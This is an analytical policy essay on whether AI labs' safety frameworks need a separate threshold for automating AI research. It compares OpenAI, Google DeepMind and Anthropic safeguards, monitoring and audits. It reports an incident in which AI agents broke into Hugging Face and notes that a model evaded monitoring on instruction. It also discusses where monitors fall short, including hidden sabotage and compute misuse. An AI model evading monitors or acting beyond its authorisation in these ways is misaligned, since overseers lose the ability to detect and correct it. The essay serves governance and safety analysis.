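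Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI describes this standard as a goal, because each new level of AI capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

Writing a safety case before a training run avoids waiting for a release, but the developer has to predict what the training will produce. Experience is a reasonable guide if the run is similar to the last one, but the prediction is much less reliable if AI agents have changed the training method and the run is likely to bring a large gain in ability. Safety cases for training could therefore become weaker as research speeds up, unless companies split runs into smaller steps and review the evidence after each one.

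### Continuous monitoring

A company can monitor its models continuously instead of assessing them more often. Before the July incident, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the attack began. By August, it required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it required monitoring of all tool use.

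The system uses small detectors to examine the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These read the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot.

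By November, OpenAI had added faster controls. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on the 18th, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Models train without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can halt model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers all internal uses that involve tools.

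When a serious alert needs a human decision, the alert could take half an hour and the decision another half-hour, while carrying out the order to stop takes 35 seconds. An hour is much shorter than the eight days OpenAI took to detect the break-in, but agents can do a lot in that time. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. A company with a fixed number of chips would therefore have to give up about a sixth of that activity to make room for monitoring. The amount varies widely between workloads, and competitors that skip monitoring can use the capacity for research.

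OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but probably optimistic as a guide to future incidents, because OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour, and a future attack may look different.

The monitors also rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Astra evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) combines monitoring with fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which investigators look for hidden problems. Each method has weaknesses, and a company that relied on monitoring alone could miss a model that had learned to avoid suspicion.

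Even perfect monitoring would show only what models do, not everything they can do. A model that could help a specialist design a virus might spend months writing training code without showing that ability, so someone has to test for it. A company can run automated question sets on every checkpoint, but a trial that measures whether people succeed in a laboratory takes much longer. If such a trial took two months and progress ran at five times the normal pace, the company's newest model could be almost 14 points ahead of the one in the trial by the end. Biology would then have the most out-of-date assessments, even though defences there are likely to take longest to prepare.

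## What a separate threshold for research automation adds

Earlier tests and closer monitoring help only if a company responds to the findings with the right safeguards. The fifth premise of the downstream approach is that the safeguards attached to biological, cyber and misalignment thresholds are also the ones needed for a model that does AI research. One way to check this is to remove the research-automation threshold from a company's safety framework and see which duties disappear because no other threshold imposes them.

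The companies' duties differ in how binding they are. OpenAI words its safeguards as requirements, although it may adjust them if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends levels of security but can decide that a lower level is adequate. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies do not.

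### OpenAI

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The only safeguards OpenAI requires at this level are the security controls it also requires for models rated High in biology or cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra is already rated High in biology, so removing the High level for self-improvement would not remove any of its safeguards. The only change would be that OpenAI no longer had to measure research ability at each major release.

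Critical self-improvement means fully automated AI research. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. The biological and cyber categories require the same halt at Critical, so deleting the self-improvement threshold would matter only for a model that could automate research without being Critical in either of them. OpenAI's models seem to be developing in the opposite order, since GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cyber while still below High in self-improvement.

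OpenAI might therefore already have its Critical cyber safeguards in place when a successor to Astra becomes able to automate research. Many of these safeguards would be useful then. OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved checkpoints, isolates its workloads and monitors all its use of tools. New Astra models must also pass alignment tests before internal use, and OpenAI restricts them at first, before making them widely available to staff as coding agents.

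These measures make theft and unauthorised actions less likely, but OpenAI gives a different reason for its Critical self-improvement level. It warns that new capabilities and risks could emerge too quickly for it to identify and reduce them through its oversight practices. OpenAI's monitors may not flag an agent's authorised change to a training method, even if no person understands the change.

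For OpenAI, the premise holds at the High level but partly fails at the Critical level. Without the self-improvement category, OpenAI would not have to ask whether safeguards designed for a model with dangerous hacking abilities were also enough for an automated research organisation.

### Google DeepMind

Deleting the research automation threshold would remove more from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). The framework bases its security levels for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on a five-level scale from the US research organisation RAND. Google DeepMind added level 2+, which strengthens level 2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

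| Threshold | Recommended security level | Risk review before high-risk internal use |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 2+ | Not required |
| Cyberattack | 2+ | Not required |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | Not required |
| Stealth and situational awareness | None specified | Required |
| Acceleration of AI research | 3 | Required, with a safety case |
| Full automation of AI research | 4 | Required, with a safety case |

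Without the two research thresholds, Google DeepMind would not recommend security above level 2+ for any model. It considers higher levels unnecessary for cyber because automated defences could limit the damage from a stolen model, and stronger security would slow innovation. For CBRN weapons, it argues that the groups a model would help most are unlikely to be able to carry out a sophisticated theft.

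Neither argument applies to a model that can do AI research. A thief with enough computing power could use it to build more powerful models, including ones with the biological or cyber skills that the stolen model lacked. Google DeepMind warns that this could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence against rapidly improving AI. A biological or cyber test would not reveal this danger, because it measures only what the model can do now.

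A defender of the downstream approach could recommend level 4 for dangerous cyber models instead. Research models would often get the stronger protection too, but so would many models for which Google DeepMind thinks the cost is not justified.

The thresholds also differ on internal use. For the three kinds of misuse, Google DeepMind requires safeguards only before external release. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that research models are different because they could act in ways nobody directed and a company is likely to build them into its own development process. Google DeepMind therefore extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of these models.

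Some of this protection would remain if the research automation threshold were deleted. Google DeepMind's stealth threshold covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. The company would still have to assess the risk from these models regularly, including the risk from internal use, but would not need a full safety case.

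The structure of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives the downstream approach some support. The September 2025 version had separate sets of thresholds for research ability and misalignment, but the current version combines them in one section. The company could go further and make research ability a factor in its misalignment assessments. It would still need to choose a level of research ability at which to move from security level 2+ to level 3.

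### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy attaches the longest list of safeguards to research automation.

| Safeguard | Where else the policy supports it | If Anthropic deleted the research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Security at about RAND level 4 | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Recommended only once a model crossed that threshold |
| Protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access | No equivalent | Disappears |
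| Evidence that models do not have dangerous goals | Misalignment threshold | Remains, at a lower standard |
| Logs of all critical AI development | Anthropic's general safety plans | Remains as a goal, without a threshold |
| Compulsory outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports | No equivalent | Disappears |

At its research automation threshold, Anthropic recommends security strong enough that stealing a model would not make even teams backed by leading states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its threshold for new biological weapons also points to roughly level 4 security, so the recommendation would still apply without the research threshold, but it might take effect later. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it might soon cross the research threshold, whereas it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was still below the upper biological threshold.

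The recommendation on insiders has no full substitute. It covers employees and contractors up to the chief executive, and calls for internal rules backed by monitoring, access controls or divided access so that no one person can get around them. Anthropic's reasons are that internal tools have fewer restrictions than public products and that an insider might secretly modify a model. The misalignment threshold also recommends restricting access, but mainly to stop AI models from carrying out sabotage. Limits on a chief executive also address the danger that a few people could direct a large automated research programme without anyone else's cooperation.

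Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. This plan, called "eyes on everything", appears beside the research threshold, but that part of the policy only summarises commitments made elsewhere, including in a roadmap of public goals. Deleting the threshold would therefore not cancel the logging, but it would remove the link between this goal and a particular level of danger. Anthropic can also change the roadmap.

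Anthropic's duty to get an outside review depends on the research threshold. It must arrange a review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that a reader could not properly assess its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the research threshold. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees almost everything, and publishes an opinion on the report's reasoning and redactions.

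METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February report before Anthropic had a duty to arrange outside review, so such reviews can happen without a threshold. Without a threshold, however, Anthropic could stop arranging them at any time. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could still ask for a review, but that review could be private.

### Moving the duties to other thresholds

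A defender of the downstream approach can accept these results and attach the lost duties to other thresholds and assessments, since neither outside review nor restrictions on employees require a category for automated R&D. For example, Anthropic could require outside review for any model above its misalignment threshold and cover threats from insiders in its biological assessment.

Without a separate threshold, safeguards for research automation could come too early or too late. Anthropic's misalignment threshold applies to heavily used models with only a moderate ability to act independently and deceptively. Attaching level 4 security to it would cover many models long before they could run a research programme. Attaching the requirement to the threshold for new biological weapons instead might delay it too long for a model that was excellent at machine learning but mediocre at biology.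 A separate threshold lets a company wait to impose expensive safeguards until a model's research ability makes them worthwhile.

### Frameworks without a research threshold

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Not all of these frameworks treat research automation separately. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's August 2025 Risk Management Framework covered malicious use and loss of control.

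Under Meta's 2025 rules, the company would not release a model that significantly helped someone towards a catastrophic attack, and would restrict access to a core research team. It would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such an attack. These are strong measures against misuse by outsiders, but a model that could automate research would not trigger them unless it was also dangerous in cyber, chemistry or biology. Even then, restricting access to the research team would leave the model with the people most likely to use it to build a successor.

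xAI's treatment of loss of control was closer to what automated research needs, because it considered how models behave. Its main measure was a benchmark of honesty, on which xAI aimed for a model to lie less than half the time. Honesty matters if agents report the results of experiments, but a company could meet this target while letting its agents rewrite training code without review. Neither framework supplied an equivalent of Google DeepMind's safety case for internal research models or Anthropic's limits on insiders.

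A company may have a safeguard even if its written framework does not require it. For example, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced monitoring that went beyond its framework and did not depend on a model's score for self-improvement.

### Why research ability is hard to measure

A threshold is useful only if a company can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI's tests for self-improvement cover several parts of research, including finding bugs, writing fast code for chips and improving small models. In one test, NanoGPT, an agent with a single chip tries to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard. The score is

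*score* = (*t*₀ − *t*) / *t*₀,

where *t*₀ is the original training time and *t* is the agent's time. The score cannot fall below 0. If the original run took 100 minutes and the agent's version took 40, the score would be 0.6. The best human solution scores about 0.72.

An agent that beat this record would have a valuable skill, but might be unable to choose a promising research direction or manage a training run on thousands of chips. OpenAI warns that the test does not show that a model can design and run training at the largest scale. A set of narrow tests can therefore miss the skills that limit progress. It can also overstate the usefulness of a model that is good at each task but cannot combine them.

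Research ability is easier to measure than biological ability in one respect. Google DeepMind points out that attackers may try harder than a company's testers to get dangerous help from a model, so a biological test can underestimate the risk. Nobody is likely to try harder than Google to use Google's models for AI research, so the company can learn from its own daily work as well as from tests. Outsiders can't easily check this evidence, though, and when METR worked at Anthropic, its estimates ranged widely even though it had inside access.

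### Loose wording and lines in the wrong place

The written thresholds also leave a lot to judgement. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern and reported that Astra was below High in self-improvement. Both statements can be true, since an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer. But a company has no obvious way to decide when a tool that works much faster than a person and makes different mistakes has become as useful as that engineer.

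Thresholds for full automation look clearer, but their cost limits differ. Google DeepMind's applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at approximately the same total cost. Anthropic's applies when models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year and models could do their work for $4 billion, the models would meet Anthropic's cost condition but not Google DeepMind's.

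A threshold for full automation may come too late. If agents did 95 percent of the research and people did an indispensable 5 percent, the company would not have crossed it, even though people might understand very little of the work. A lower threshold would give earlier warning but might measure the wrong thing. AI systems wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May, but in August they completed only 26 percent of its R&D work with just high-level supervision. Anthropic would have crossed an 80 percent threshold for code while people still directed most of the research.

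Companies could also satisfy a simple rule without addressing the concern behind it. If a law required a person to approve every training run, a manager could approve a long list of runs without reading them. A regulator could require "meaningful" approval, but would then have to judge what counted as meaningful, which would make the rule harder to enforce.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for a paper published in 2026, and 20 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But many doubted that anyone could define red lines for it. The sample is too small to show reliably how common the concern is across the field. The doubts about red lines are more informative because the interviewees knew the work and could question red lines without dismissing the risk.

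But thresholds for other risks are also poorly worded. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most companies had not set numerical limits on the risk they would accept or specified which capabilities would make them pause development. If vague thresholds were reason enough to abandon a category, companies would also have to abandon much of their work on biology and cyber.

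OpenAI's response to Astra suggests that a company can better handle a vague threshold by applying the safeguards once it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed it. In July, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for research. Under such a rule, the extra safeguards would have applied from then on, even without a precise estimate. However, a company might spend heavily on security and review before it needs them.

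### Reporting automation alongside domain results

Companies could also publish figures on research automation alongside their biological and cyber results, without setting a threshold for it. In their earlier paper on measurement, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computing power, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight.

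Such figures would help assessors interpret the other results. A rapid rise in the agents' share of research would be a reason to repeat a biological test earlier. The figures could also reveal a loss of oversight that no test of the finished model would show. Suppose reviewers have 200 hours a week to check the agents' work. If the agents go from making 1,000 changes a week to 4,000, the average time available to review each change falls from 12 minutes to three.

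An average can mislead, because many changes are trivial and some reviews are careless. Companies may also count tasks differently, with one treating a long agent run as a single task and another dividing it into fifty. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes international standards that include common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. Common definitions would make it much harder for a company to choose the most flattering figures.

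A defender of the downstream approach can report these numbers as background information, as a doctor notes a patient's age, without conceding that research automation needs its own threshold. But in reporting them, the defender does concede that tests of models leave out something assessors need to know. And if a company promised to act when one of the figures reached a set level, that level would be a research-automation threshold, even if the company didn't call it one.

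### Four minimum safeguards

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends four safeguards for companies whose agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

1. People at the company should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems.
2. The company should be able to detect internal agents seriously misusing its computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
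3. It should quickly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic risks, including those from faster AI progress.
4. It should protect its critical AI software from theft by outsiders, employees and AI systems if rapid autonomous improvement becomes possible.

To detect misuse of computing power, a company could start by comparing the chip time it used with the work it had approved and investigating any difference. Suppose a company had 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and could not account for 2 percent of their time. Over 30 days, the missing time would amount to about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Small gaps can therefore hide a substantial training run. The comparison would not catch an agent that misused an approved run, so the company would also need to monitor what its agents did.

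Existing domain rules cover parts of this list. OpenAI's cyber safeguards include monitoring for unauthorised actions, and the thresholds for biology and cyber require protection against theft. State laws require reports of some serious incidents, but faster progress is not itself an incident, so a company might have nothing to report until something went wrong. The duty to understand training and testing has the weakest equivalent in these rules, because biological and cyber thresholds are defined by what a model can do and contain little about what its developers know.

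As written, the four safeguards begin when agents significantly automate or accelerate research. That is a research-automation threshold, though a loose one, so adopting them in this form concedes the point. A company could avoid the threshold by applying all four permanently. That would be reasonable for bookkeeping, which a well-run company needs anyway, but expensive for security against the most capable attackers. OpenAI takes a similar approach in arguing for safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, whether or not the model can do research.

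### Comprehension audits

The first of the four safeguards raises the question of how to tell whether a company's staff understand their own systems. Comprehension audits, proposed in October 2026, would check this directly. An auditor could pick recent changes to training or testing at random and ask the people responsible to explain what each change did, why the company made it and how it might fail. The auditor could also ask them to predict the result of a small experiment before running it, which would make the audit harder to fake.

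Random selection allows the auditor to draw conclusions about changes that nobody examined. If staff do not understand a share *q* of the changes, the probability that a sample of *n* includes at least one of these is about

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If staff fail to understand 5 percent of the changes, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one they don't understand. If the share is 1 percent, the auditor needs a sample of 299 for the same chance. Both samples are manageable even for a company whose agents make thousands of changes a week, as long as the auditor can recognise a bad explanation.

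Sampling is much less useful against a single deliberate flaw. If one of 10,000 changes contained sabotage, an audit of 299 would have only about a 3 percent chance of selecting it. Staff might also understand each change without seeing how several interact, or repeat an explanation an AI system had prepared for them. An audit can reveal that people are losing track of the research in general, but finding particular faults would still require monitoring and code review.

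A defender of the downstream approach could include these audits in a misalignment assessment, since they affect how far assessors can trust the evidence that a model is safe. This would not require testing the model's research ability or estimating how fast AI was progressing. But the company would have to decide what to do if its staff failed an audit. If it had to slow its agents until staff caught up, it would have accepted a limit on research automation based on how much its staff understood.
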